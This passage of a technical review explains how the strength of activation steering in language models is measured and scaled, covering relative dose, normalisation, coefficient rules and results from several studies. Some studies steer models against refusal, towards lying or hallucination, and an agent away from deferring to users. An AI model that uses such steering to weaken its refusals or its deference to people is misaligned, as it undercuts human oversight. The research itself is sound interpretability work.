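| Relative dose, η | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Effect per unit of relative dose, k | 4 | 2 |
| Change in logit | 1.2 | 0.48 |

Steering at layer B is four times as strong when measured by displacement, slightly weaker when measured by relative dose, and less than half as strong when measured by its effect on the logit.

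An unnormalised mean-difference vector v partly compensates for the growth of the stream. Because v is computed from the same activations, doubling every activation at a layer would also double v, and coefficient 1 would give the same relative dose. A unit direction doesn't compensate, because its length is the same at every layer. But v doesn't always grow in proportion to h. If the stream gets longer because a component common to positive and negative texts grows, subtraction removes that component from v, and the relative dose falls.

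### Several layers and many tokens

Some methods add a vector at several layers, so the direct effects accumulate. Ten displacements of length 1 add up to 10 if they point in the same direction, but only to about 3.2 if they are mutually perpendicular. Real vectors are often closer to the first case. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Vu and Nguyen found that refusal directions from different layers were highly similar wherever the model strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

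Small relative doses at each layer can still add up to a large one. Suppose the stream grows by 4.5% per layer and the program adds the same direction at ten successive layers, each time at a relative dose of 0.05. By the tenth, the added vectors together are 0.41 times as long as the stream would be without them. The earlier additions become relatively smaller as the stream grows, but only slightly over so few layers.

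The mean-difference vector at one layer already includes differences carried forward from earlier layers, so adding vectors at several layers counts those differences more than once. If positive and negative texts differ by 4 units at layer 12 and the same difference persists at layer 13, adding both vectors moves the stream by 8 units, twice the difference between the texts. This doesn't count any further change that later blocks make as a result.

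The dose also depends on the number of steered tokens. Turner and colleagues added their vectors only to the first positions of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the prompt. Applying a displacement of 8 at one layer to 200 generated tokens means making 200 separate additions. Each token has its own residual stream, so these additions interact through attention, whereas additions at several layers accumulate in the same stream.

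An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights that sum to 1. If steering shifts all of those vectors by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount. If steering shifts only one vector, and that vector has a weight of 0.02, the average shifts by 2% of that amount. This holds only while the weights stay fixed, and steering can change them. Steering many tokens instead of one therefore strengthens the effect on later tokens, but not in proportion to the number of steered tokens.

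Steered text also becomes part of the context, so if the vector changes an early word, later tokens depend on that word as well as on the vector. A multiple-choice score depends on a single prediction, so it does not measure this feedback.

Raj chose coefficients using multiple-choice behaviour scores, while limiting the loss on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, then used them to generate open-ended answers. Each of the 288 sets of answers had one unsteered answer and one steered in each direction. In 12 sets, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering against refusal and five when steering towards hallucination. Both the task and the number of steered tokens changed, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the instability came from adding the vector repeatedly.

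## Does the coefficient measure how strongly a concept is expressed?

It is tempting to read the coefficient as an amount of the trait, so that text steered towards joy at coefficient 2 should be twice as joyful as at coefficient 1. The argument for this reading has four steps:

1. A concept such as joy has a direction in the residual stream.
2. The stream's coordinate along that direction is the concept's intensity.
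3. The rest of the model responds linearly to that coordinate.
4. Steering adds α‖v‖ to the coordinate, so the coefficient sets the intensity.

Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion is too strong, because the coefficient could at most measure a change in intensity. Suppose a gloomy prompt gives a coordinate of −3 and a cheerful one gives 5. A displacement of 4 along the direction raises them to 1 and 9, so the same coefficient leaves the two prompts at different intensities.

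Even if the coefficient measures only changes in how strongly a concept is expressed, it has to meet three requirements. A larger coefficient must always produce more of the concept. Equal steps in the coefficient must produce equal increases, or a coefficient of 2 will not have twice the effect of a coefficient of 1. A step of a given size must also produce the same increase on different prompts and for different concepts.

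### Checking the premises

The first premise is only roughly true. Steering works for many concepts, but Braun found almost perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour that steered about equally well on average. If several directions represent a concept, the same coefficient can correspond to a different intensity along each one.

Contrast sets don't establish the second premise. They contain only two levels, trait present and trait absent, so they don't show whether an activation halfway between the two means expresses half as much of the trait. A coefficient of 3 moves an average negative activation three times the distance to the positive mean, and the texts provide no evidence about what an activation there expresses.

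A coordinate can also track a trait without controlling it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steers a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Yap's vectors come from classifiers trained on sparse-autoencoder features, so they are not mean differences.

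At layer 21, the classifiers for eagerness to use tools and risk calibration (here, willingness to try new or uncertain approaches) explained 79.2% and 79.5% of the variance in their labels. Their steering vectors had similar lengths and were almost perpendicular. Adding the tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, while adding the risk vector mainly stopped it from asking questions, without replacing them with other actions. The risk vector also moderately raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files (Cohen's d of 0.40), so Yap may go too far in calling the risk direction causally inert.

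RMS normalisation alone makes the third premise fail at high doses. Suppose the stream is perpendicular to the steering direction and the relative dose is η. After normalisation, the coordinate along the steering direction is √D · η/√(1 + η²), and the stream's original contents are multiplied by 1/√(1 + η²).

| Relative dose, η | Coordinate after normalisation, divided by √D | Share of the original content that remains |
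|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 10% |

The coordinate grows almost in proportion to the dose up to a relative dose of 0.2. Raising the relative dose from 1 to 10 increases the coordinate by only 41%, while most of the information about the prompt disappears. The attention and feed-forward blocks add their own nonlinearities.

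### A model in which the third premise holds exactly

Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid these complications in their simplified model, which has no blocks or normalisation. They divide the vocabulary into equally large concepts that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens of only one concept. A token has the same probability after every context of its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after every other context. They also assume perfect training, so the unsteered model reproduces these probabilities exactly. They concede that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens.

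As in the example with lowercase letters, steering with coefficient α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) before rescaling. M measures how the token's log-probability differs between positive and negative contexts, and it is above zero only for tokens of the target concept. The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore linear in α, and raising α by 1 changes them by the difference between the tokens' M values, whatever the prompt.

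Probabilities behave differently, because they have to share a total of 1. Suppose the next word is "ecstatic", "pleasant" or "ordinary", with M values of 2, 1 and 0 and unsteered probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. (Only differences between M values matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary.) At coefficient 2, the multipliers are e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e² ≈ 7.39 and 1. They give weights of 0.546, 0.665 and 0.900, and dividing by their sum gives the third row:

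| Coefficient | "ecstatic" | "pleasant" | "ordinary" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The probability of "pleasant", the mildly joyful word, peaks near coefficient 2.25, but no coefficient makes it the most likely word. Below 2.25 the most likely word is "ordinary", and above 2.25 it is "ecstatic". An intermediate coefficient therefore produces more of a mixture of plain and ecstatic continuations than mild ones. This depends on the starting probabilities. If "pleasant" began at 0.15 and "ordinary" at 0.84, "pleasant" would be the most likely word between coefficients 1.7 and 2.7.

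The effect also depends on the prompt. On a happier prompt, with starting probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, the probability of "pleasant" falls at every positive coefficient. At coefficient 2, "pleasant" has fallen to 0.18 and "ecstatic" has risen to 0.81.

### Three theorems and a limit

The first theorem generalises the rise and fall of "pleasant". A token's probability grows as long as its M is above the average M under the current steered distribution, and that average rises as the coefficient increases. Each token's probability therefore peaks exactly once, except that tokens with the highest M rise throughout and those with the lowest fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that a middle range of coefficients is useful, where the target tokens have become more probable but a few of them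 do not yet dominate.

According to the second theorem, the total probability of the target concept always rises with the coefficient α. This meets the first requirement for a semantic scale, at least in the simplified model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the curve as a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends, and write it as the hyperbolic tangent of a function of α. But any probability equals ½[1 + tanh(L/2)], where L is its log-odds, so the theorem amounts to the claim that L keeps rising with α. L need not rise in equal steps. In the example, the log-odds of a joyful word increase by 1.16 between α = 0 and α = 1 and by 1.91 between α = 4 and α = 5, as "ecstatic" replaces "pleasant" among the joyful words.

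The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Near zero, steering raises it by

½ × (average variance of M) × α²

where the variance is over the next tokens in each context, and the average is over contexts. On the first prompt in the example, the variance is 0.118. Doubling the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the extra loss from 0.0006 to 0.0025, about four times as much. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum of its loss. The same reasoning applies to any smooth change to such a model, so the quadratic form is not peculiar to steering.

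Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance, which in their theorem means how well the model predicts text like its training data. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task, and Li and colleagues used it to make Alpaca more truthful.

In a real transformer steered with a very large coefficient, each later block receives a normalised input, so the blocks' outputs stay bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation removes the length of the sum, and the logits approach those obtained by decoding the normalised steering vector alone. If steering covers every position, all prompts end up with the same next-token probabilities. The cross-entropy also levels off, whereas in the simplified model it would keep growing roughly in proportion to α.

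The distribution at this limit may not be the most intense form of the concept. When a model was steered towards lying with a coefficient of 200, its most likely tokens included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words are related to lying, but a model that produces them is not necessarily telling bigger lies.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The models ranged in size from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. They also tested versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral.

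The loss curves agreed best with the theory. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy formed a U around coefficient zero and levelled off at large coefficients. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also fell as steering towards evil became stronger.

Most of the tracked tokens rose and fell as predicted, even with only ten positive and ten negative texts. The agreement was weaker in early layers, where the tokens that peaked or came to dominate were less often related to the concept. At the last layer, the dominant tokens were the ones with the most extreme M, which makes sense because no later block transforms the steered stream. This was generally not the case at intermediate layers.

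To measure the probability of a concept, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, but the appendix calls the prediction only partially verified, "more often true than false". There were several kinds of mismatch:

- Steering in early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
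- Harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy.
- For some layers and concepts, punctuation became the likeliest next token over a range of coefficients, and the text degenerated.
- Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil.

The dip resembles the three-word example. Loosely related words gain probability first, then lose it to more extreme ones, so a judge that accepts both can record an early rise followed by a fall. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count, removed most of the early rise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues wrote that prompt after seeing the problem, so the cleaner curve helps explain the mismatch more than it independently tests the theorem.

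The main judging prompt tested only whether the concept was present, and any word linked to it was enough, even in a sentence that made no sense. A perfect sigmoid under this test would therefore show only how often outputs contain evil, because a text with one cruel remark would count as much as a text full of cruelty.

### Responses that look linear

Some experiments find that equal increases in dose produce roughly equal changes in expression. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models towards five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They built unit directions from mean differences and used seven relative doses between −0.20 and 0.20. They then measured each model's score on a moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score rose with the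 dose and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variance.

The figure of 68 overstates how common linearity is, because Yu and colleagues used the same test to choose the layer. They tried every layer, kept those that passed, and picked the one with the steepest slope per unit of displacement. The result means nearly every combination had at least one layer with a near-linear response.

Curves that bend considerably can also pass a 90% threshold. If the response is proportional to tanh(10η), raising the relative dose from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only about a quarter as much as raising it from 0 to 0.1, yet a straight line fitted to the seven doses explains 94% of the variance. Some of the actual fits were closer than this, with the line explaining more than 97% for care, fairness and sanctity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

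The slopes differed widely, even where the responses were linear. These are the changes in questionnaire score per unit of displacement in that model, each at the best layer for the concern:

| Concern | Slope | Displacement needed for the same change as care |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 1.0 times |
| Fairness | 0.191 | 1.3 times |
| Sanctity | 0.187 | 1.3 times |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 3.0 times |
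| Authority | 0.041 | 5.8 times |

Equal coefficients along these unit directions therefore change the model's answers by very different amounts. The effect also depends on which vector is used for a given concern. Yu and colleagues built a second set of unit directions from the ten sparse-autoencoder features most similar to each mean difference. With each kind of vector at its own best layer, the second set gave a steeper slope per unit of relative dose than the mean differences did in 17 of 20 comparisons.

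The questionnaire score does not separate intensity from frequency either, because it is the average of the five options weighted by their probabilities. A model certain to answer 3 has the same score as one equally likely to answer 1 or 5. Steering can therefore raise the score in equal steps by moving probability from 1 to 5, without ever making a moderate answer likely.

Whether equal increases in dose have equal effects can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. *They Infer What You Meant*, a 2026 study of whether models act on a user's intentions, steered a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters towards simply acknowledging what users shared. The model did so on 65% of 60 test messages without steering, 82% at a relative dose of 0.5 and 98% at 1. The two increases are nearly equal in percentage points, but they are 0.9 and 2.4 in log-odds. A relative dose of 1.5 made the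 text incoherent.

### Curves that bend, jump or only fall

Over wider ranges of coefficients, trait expression often rises and then falls. Bas and Novak used coefficients from 1 to 20 in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). For most personas, trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. A minority of traits, mostly style and formatting, gained from stronger steering, perhaps because a text can follow a format even when its content no longer makes sense.

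This decline is consistent with the theorem that the concept's probability always rises, because the theorem concerns the total probability of a fixed set of tokens, whereas Bas and Novak's judges scored whole answers. An answer that keeps repeating joyful words can contain many concept tokens and still not read as if a joyful person wrote it.

Yap found three shapes of response in the 35-billion-parameter agent. The table gives the average number of actions other than asking the user, over 50 scenarios per condition. The figures in brackets are the share of scenarios with no tool call. The program added the vectors at every token position.

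| Coefficient | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | – | – |

Yap describes autonomy and deference as inverted U-shapes, in which the effect grows with the coefficient and then collapses, and tool use as a phase transition. For tool use, moderate coefficients disrupt the output, and a higher one produces a new pattern in which 88% of tool calls are web searches. The third shape is pure suppression. Whatever the coefficient, the vectors for persistence and risk calibration made the agent ask fewer questions without making it do much else.

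The shape also depends on the measure. For the tool-use vector, the average number of actions rises at every step, while the share of scenarios without a tool call rises and then falls. Cohen's d for the number of actions rises from 0.32 to 0.63 and then falls to 0.39. It falls even though the average nearly triples at the last step, because Cohen's d divides by the variation between scenarios, which also increases a lot.

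A vector's label does not reliably predict its effect either. Yap measures deference by whether the agent asks the user for help. With the deference vector at coefficient 2, the agent asked 0.38 questions per scenario, down from 1.04, so on this measure steering towards deference made it less deferential. The training prompts defined deference more broadly, as literal obedience and reluctance to challenge the user, so asking for help may be a poor test of it.

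At the same coefficient of 3, the agent still worked with the autonomy vector but stopped producing tool calls with the deference vector. Dose could explain most of this difference, because coefficient 3 meant a displacement of 32 for the autonomy vector, which had a length of 10.58, and 86 for the deference vector, which had a length of 28.54.

Dose isn't the whole explanation. At coefficient 3, the tool-use vector's displacement was 12.8 times the residual stream's RMS, and the agent still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios, whereas the deference vector caused a complete collapse at 10.2 times. If the RMS is taken over the stream's 2,048 entries, the relative doses were about 0.28 and 0.23. Yap concludes that tolerance depends on the direction of the displacement as well as its size. The two vectors also acted at different layers, 21 and 15, which could account for some of the difference.

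The same vector at the same coefficient can have quite different effects depending on which tokens it is added to. Adding the autonomy vector at coefficient 2 to every position raised the average number of actions from 0.30 to 2.10, but adding it only to the prompt raised the average to 1.16. Adding it only to the generated tokens gave an average of 0.32, which was statistically indistinguishable from no steering.

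In other experiments, concepts reach different maximum levels. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven ways of asking questions. The score for matching the intended type rose with the coefficient for all seven, but its maximum was above 0.9 for four types, about 0.7 for two and about 0.6 for one. So if a coefficient gives a score of 0.8 for one type, there may be no coefficient that gives the same score for another.

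A rising curve may also be partly due to the size of the added vector, whatever its direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors for critical personas with ten random vectors and found that the random vectors' effect on sycophancy also changed with the coefficient. In a Gemma model, the persona vectors' effect differed from that of the random vectors only at a coefficient of 1,000. In a Qwen model, some conditions had already degraded the output at 500.

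### How far a linear reading holds

Researchers often summarise a dose-response curve by its slope. Tan and colleagues' steerability measure, which Braun also uses, does this. The slope is a reasonable summary if the curve is nearly straight over their range of coefficients, −1.5 to 1.5. Over Bas and Novak's range of 1 to 20, most personas had a negative slope, even though small coefficients had increased the trait.

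*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects to comparing slopes for this reason, and because slopes shrink near a ceiling. It instead compares horizontal shifts in the dose that produces half the maximum effect. In the three-word example, raising the coefficient from 0 to 2 increases the probability of a joyful word by 0.47 on the first prompt but by only 0.19 on the happier one, where it starts at 0.80. Judged by slope, the vector looks less effective on the happier prompt, but it has the same effect on the log-odds between any two words on both prompts. The probability of a joyful word reaches one half at coefficient 1.79 on the first prompt and at −1.10 on the second. This shift of 2.89 reflects how much more joyful the second prompt was before steering.

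A linear reading of the coefficient is most defensible for small pushes along one vector, at one layer and on one prompt, with the outcome measured in logits. At a relative dose of 0.2, normalisation then causes a departure from proportionality of only about 2%, and Yu and colleagues' range of near-linear scores also ends at this dose. This limit is not universal, since the Qwen model in *They Infer What You Meant* stayed coherent at a relative dose of 1, while Yap's deference vector may have caused a collapse at about 0.23. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found erratic curves at early layers, so the choice of layer matters too.

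At small doses, the response on a single prompt is closer to linear, but the slope still differs between prompts. It was negative on some of Tan and colleagues' questions. Where the response is linear, doubling the coefficient doubles the change in log-odds on that prompt, but how much more joyful the text becomes has to be measured separately.

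## Rules for scaling the added vector

Most rules for setting the strength of additive steering keep the direction fixed and change only how far the residual stream moves along it. They add a multiple of the unit direction û = v/‖v‖ and differ in how they set the multiplier.

| Rule | What the program adds | What equal settings keep equal | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | αv | The multiple of the average difference between the sets | Length of the activation |
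| Unit direction | αû | Displacement | Lengths of v and of the activation |
| Common length | αmû, where m is the average length of all behaviours' vectors at that layer | Displacement across behaviours at one layer | Differences in length between behaviours |
| Fraction of the layer mean | ηrû, where r is the mean length of the activations at that layer | Average relative dose | Length of v, differences between tokens |
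| Fraction of the token's length | η‖h‖û | Relative dose at every token | Length of v |
| Standard deviations | ασû, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along û | Shift relative to the natural spread | Lengths of v and of the activation |
| Target projection | (z − h·û)û, where z is the positive set's mean projection on û | Final position along û | Where each token started |

For a fixed vector and layer, five of these rules each add a constant amount at every token, so anyone who knows the lengths can convert a coefficient exactly from one rule to another. The choice between them matters when an experimenter uses one coefficient for several behaviours, layers or models, or searches the same range of coefficients in each. The per-token fraction and the target projection add different amounts to different tokens, so no constant coefficient under the other five rules can reproduce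 them.

### One vector under seven rules

Suppose v has length 4 and the activations at its layer have a mean length of 40. The program steers two tokens. The first token's activation has length 32 and a projection of −1 on û, and the second's has length 50 and a projection of 2. Positive texts have a mean projection of 3 and negative texts have a mean projection of −1, a difference equal to the length of v. Within each set, the projections have a standard deviation of 1.5. The common-length rule also uses the average length of all the behaviours' vectors, which is 5 here.

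| Rule and setting | Added to the first token | Added to the second token | Final projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference, coefficient 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 and 10 |
| Unit direction, coefficient 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Common length, coefficient 2 | 10 | 10 | 9 and 12 |
| 10% of the layer mean | 4 | 4 | 3 and 6 |
| 10% of the token's length | 3.2 | 5 | 2.2 and 7 |
| Two standard deviations | 3 | 3 | 2 and 5 |
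| Target projection | 4 | 1 | 3 and 3 |

The number 2 appears in four rows and produces displacements of 2, 3, 8 and 10. The rules also differ in how they affect the gap between the tokens, which start 3 apart along û. A constant displacement preserves the gap, the per-token fraction widens it to 4.8 by pushing the longer activation further, and the target projection closes it.

### Lengths taken from the vectors

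A coefficient of 1 is a natural unit for the raw mean difference because it moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one, whatever the layer or model. The dose relative to the residual stream's norm can still vary a lot. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the raw vector's norm was between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's in Qwen3 models of different sizes.

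A unit direction has no such reference point and does not get longer when all the activations do, but it is convenient for mixing traits. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a chatbot's personality at each turn of a conversation by adding up vectors for five traits. The system predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each trait, drops small coefficients, and by default gives every vector length 1 "to stabilize composition across traits and layers". If two raw vectors had lengths 2 and 8, equal coefficients would let the second trait dominate. Limiting the coefficients does not determine the total displacement, which also depends on the angles between the vectors.

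Raj instead rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to a common length, which is their average length at each layer. Equal coefficients then give equal displacements for all seven behaviours at a given layer, but the common length varies between layers. Raj notes that coefficients still cannot be compared across layers or models, so he also reports the relative dose.

The common length also depends on which behaviours the experimenter includes. If seven vectors have an average length of 5, replacing one of length 3 with one of length 17 raises the average to 7. At coefficient 2, the displacement for the other six behaviours grows from 10 to 14, although nothing about them has changed.

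In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024 preprint), Tan and colleagues compare vectors for the same behaviour computed from different kinds of prompts. They rescale all of them to the length of the vector from the ordinary prompts, because a longer vector could otherwise seem to steer better simply by moving the residual stream further.

### What the raw length measures

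Whether to discard the length depends on what it measures. Take the difference dᵢ within each pair, with length ℓᵢ, and let aᵢ be its cosine with v. Since ‖v‖ = v·û, and v is the average of the differences,

‖v‖ = average of dᵢ·û = average of ℓᵢaᵢ

The mean difference is longer when the individual differences are longer or agree more in direction. If every difference has length 8, an average cosine of 0.5 with the mean direction gives a vector of length 4, and an average cosine of 0.25 gives one of length 2. With few pairs, sampling error also adds length.

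In Braun's datasets, the length of the mean difference vector mostly reflected how closely the individual differences agreed in direction, and steering was less reliable when agreement was low. Adding the raw vector therefore produces a smaller displacement when the vector is less reliable, whereas scaling all vectors to unit length or another common length gives them the same displacement. This makes comparisons between directions fairer, but in practical use it removes a rough safeguard against unreliable vectors.

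How well the two sets separate depends on their spread as well as the vector's length, so the length alone is not a measure of separation. A vector of length 4 puts the means 2.7 standard deviations apart when the standard deviation is 1.5, and the sets overlap little, but only 0.7 apart when it is 6, and they overlap heavily. The length also doesn't distinguish the trait from a consistent nuisance difference between the sets, since both lengthen the vector.

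In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and the average trait score of the steered text. They conclude that one cannot use simple statistics of a vector to choose its coefficient in advance.

The result does not support that conclusion, because the test predicted the trait score, not the best coefficient. If one of two equally good vectors is twice as long, it may reach the same score with half the coefficient. The test could also miss a real effect of length. Bas and Novak found that most traits peak at a low to moderate coefficient and then decline, so a longer vector does better at small coefficients and worse at large ones. If the score is averaged over both, the two effects can cancel.

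Some vectors, such as principal components and classifier weights, have lengths that carry no information. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its vectors from classifiers that distinguish pairs of emotions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and therefore rescales them to length 1.

Unequal lengths can also distort the average itself. Suppose 95 of 100 differences have length 4 and five have length 40. The five long ones make up 200 of the total length of 580, or 34%, and can pull the average towards their own peculiarities. Rescaling each difference to length 1 before averaging reduces their share to 5%. This changes the direction of the vector, whereas the seven rules change only the size of the push along it.

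*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tested the repair on 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Steering improved for 12 of them, and no concept lost more than one point. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest. Concepts whose differences varied more in length tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.65). That pattern did not hold in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths varied less, and the paper recommends the ordinary average for those models.

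Rescaling a vector to length 1 loses information when the vector is one part of a larger one. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) splits emotion vectors into a shared part and a remainder, and tests each at its original length so that the two add up to the original vector. Suppose a vector of length 4 splits into a shared part of length about 3.9 and a perpendicular remainder of about 0.9. Rescaling both to length 1 would make the remainder as strong as the shared part. An experimenter could then find that the remainder steers well, although it contributes little to the original vector.

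Researchers who steer with unit directions can avoid much of the loss by reporting ‖v‖, which lets readers compare the displacement with the average difference between the sets.

### Lengths taken from the activations

Recent work on emotions often states strength as a fraction of the stream's length, but the same fraction can describe very different interventions. The vision-language experiments scale a unit emotion direction to 0.5 times the layer's mean length, estimated from 40 held-out images, and add it to the image tokens at one layer. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses fractions of only 0.005 to 0.05, but adds the vector at every layer. In a model with 24 layers, such as SmolLM2-1.7B, the additions at a fraction of 0.05 total 1.2 times the stream's length if the stream itself doesn't grow, so the smaller fraction could be the stronger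 intervention.

A few very long activations can inflate the layer's mean length, so that ordinary tokens receive a larger relative dose than stated. Xenos and colleagues avoid this by scaling the added vector to each token's own length, but their rule can overdose the extreme tokens instead. At a fraction of 10%, an activation of length 400 receives an added vector of length 40. When the late blocks cancel the massive activation, they do not necessarily cancel the added vector, which can then make up a much larger share of the residual stream. This matters less when the program steers only generated text, since massive activations occur mostly at the start of the prompt.

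In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues compute the standard deviation σ of each selected attention head's output along the chosen direction. At every generated token, they add a vector of length ασ in that direction, so a given α shifts every selected head by the same number of standard deviations. A fixed shift of 3 would take a head with a standard deviation of 0.1 far outside its normal range, but would usually leave a head with a standard deviation of 5 within its range.

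The value of σ depends on which activations it is computed from. The worked example uses the spread within each set, whereas Li and colleagues compute σ from true and false answers together, so their σ also reflects the distance between the two means. For equally large sets, the combined σ in the example is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so two standard deviations add 5 instead of 3. The means are 4 apart, so adding 5 takes the average negative activation past the positive mean, while adding 3 leaves it short. Li and colleagues have no theoretical argument for the best α and choose it by trying a range of values.

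The target projection removes the coefficient altogether. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compute vectors for instructions such as "answer in JSON", a structured data format. Each pair consists of the same request with and without the instruction, and they record the activations at the last token of the input. While the model generates, they add cû at one layer, with

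c = z − h·û

where z is the mean projection of the inputs that contain the instruction. Since û has length 1, the new projection is h·û + c = z, so every steered token ends up at exactly the same position along û.

Stolfo and colleagues use this formula to avoid correcting too much or too little. When the prompts contained no written instruction, steering raised the share of answers in the required format from about 10% to about 30% across four models. For instructions to include or avoid particular words, they also search values near the computed one. For answer length, they set c by hand instead, because length is a matter of degree.

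The formula also pulls back activations that have passed the target. For example, a token with a projection of 5 receives a push of −2, away from the trait. This may prevent some of the overshooting that Im and Li saw when they steered answers that already showed the trait. But it also makes it impossible to steer beyond the average positive text, which is sometimes the goal.

The target can also be wrong for some tokens. Stolfo and colleagues measure z at the last token of the input and use it as the target at every position. Suppose a comma projects to 8 on û in any text, with or without the instruction. The formula then lowers that projection by 5, even though the instruction didn't cause it.

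### Does a fraction mean the same thing at every layer?

Xenos and colleagues write that their per-token fraction "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". This is right in one geometric sense, because a given relative dose turns the next block's input through the same angle whatever the norm of the stream, provided that û has the same cosine with the stream.

A dose set as a fraction of the stream's length does not account for the natural difference between the contrast sets. In the Qwen3 models, that difference ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, so a relative dose of 0.2 would be 1.7 times the natural difference in the model where it was smallest and 0.7 times in the model where it was largest. The same dose would push the first model's activations well past the average for its positive text but leave the second model's short of that average.

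The same fraction also has different effects at different depths. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* steered models towards concepts such as Paris, with strengths scaled to the stream's length. It measured how much more likely the concept's words became relative to those of a control concept, such as Tokyo. The effect depended sharply on the layer, growing with depth and peaking about 80% of the way through the Qwen3 models. Raj, who also held the relative dose constant, found the largest side effects on other behaviours at 42% of the depth.

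The different outcomes may explain the different peaks. At a late layer, a given fraction adds a longer vector, which the residual stream carries directly to the output. If that vector points towards the word "Paris", it raises the word's logit without further processing by later blocks. Changing a behaviour such as refusal may need more processing, and an injection at 80% of the depth leaves few blocks for it.

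*Look Before You Steer* steered Gemma 2 2B with 100 sparse autoencoder features chosen for their connection to refusal. For each feature, it searched coefficients from 0.25 to 20 for the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. Seventy-three features reached this threshold at layer 22, with a median coefficient of 3. At layer 24, so many outputs broke down into fragments, repetition or nonsense that the paper excluded the layer from its main analysis.

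The paper attributes the breakdown to the growth in activation length between the two layers, from about 75 to about 188, which made the added vector about 2.5 times as long. If a given fraction had the same effect at every layer, the longer activations would have offset the longer added vector.

This explanation has not been tested in a controlled experiment. One test would be to multiply the strengths at layer 24 by 0.4, which would restore the displacement used at layer 22. If the text became coherent again, the absolute size of the displacement would be the likely cause of the incoherence. If it did not, layer 24 would be more sensitive, perhaps because only one block remains to correct a disturbance.

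The size of the doses is also uncertain. The paper's explanation multiplies the coefficient by the activation length, but its steering formula adds only the coefficient times the feature's vector. If the activation length is included, the median coefficient of 3 is a relative dose of 3, which would turn the stream by 72° if the added vector were perpendicular to it. Xenos and colleagues never use a relative dose above 1. The breakdown would then be little evidence about smaller doses such as 10%. If the activation length is left out and feature vectors have length 1, a coefficient of 3 is a relative dose of 0.04 at layer 22 and 0.016 at layer 24. The growth of the stream would then make steering weaker, so it could not explain the breakdown.

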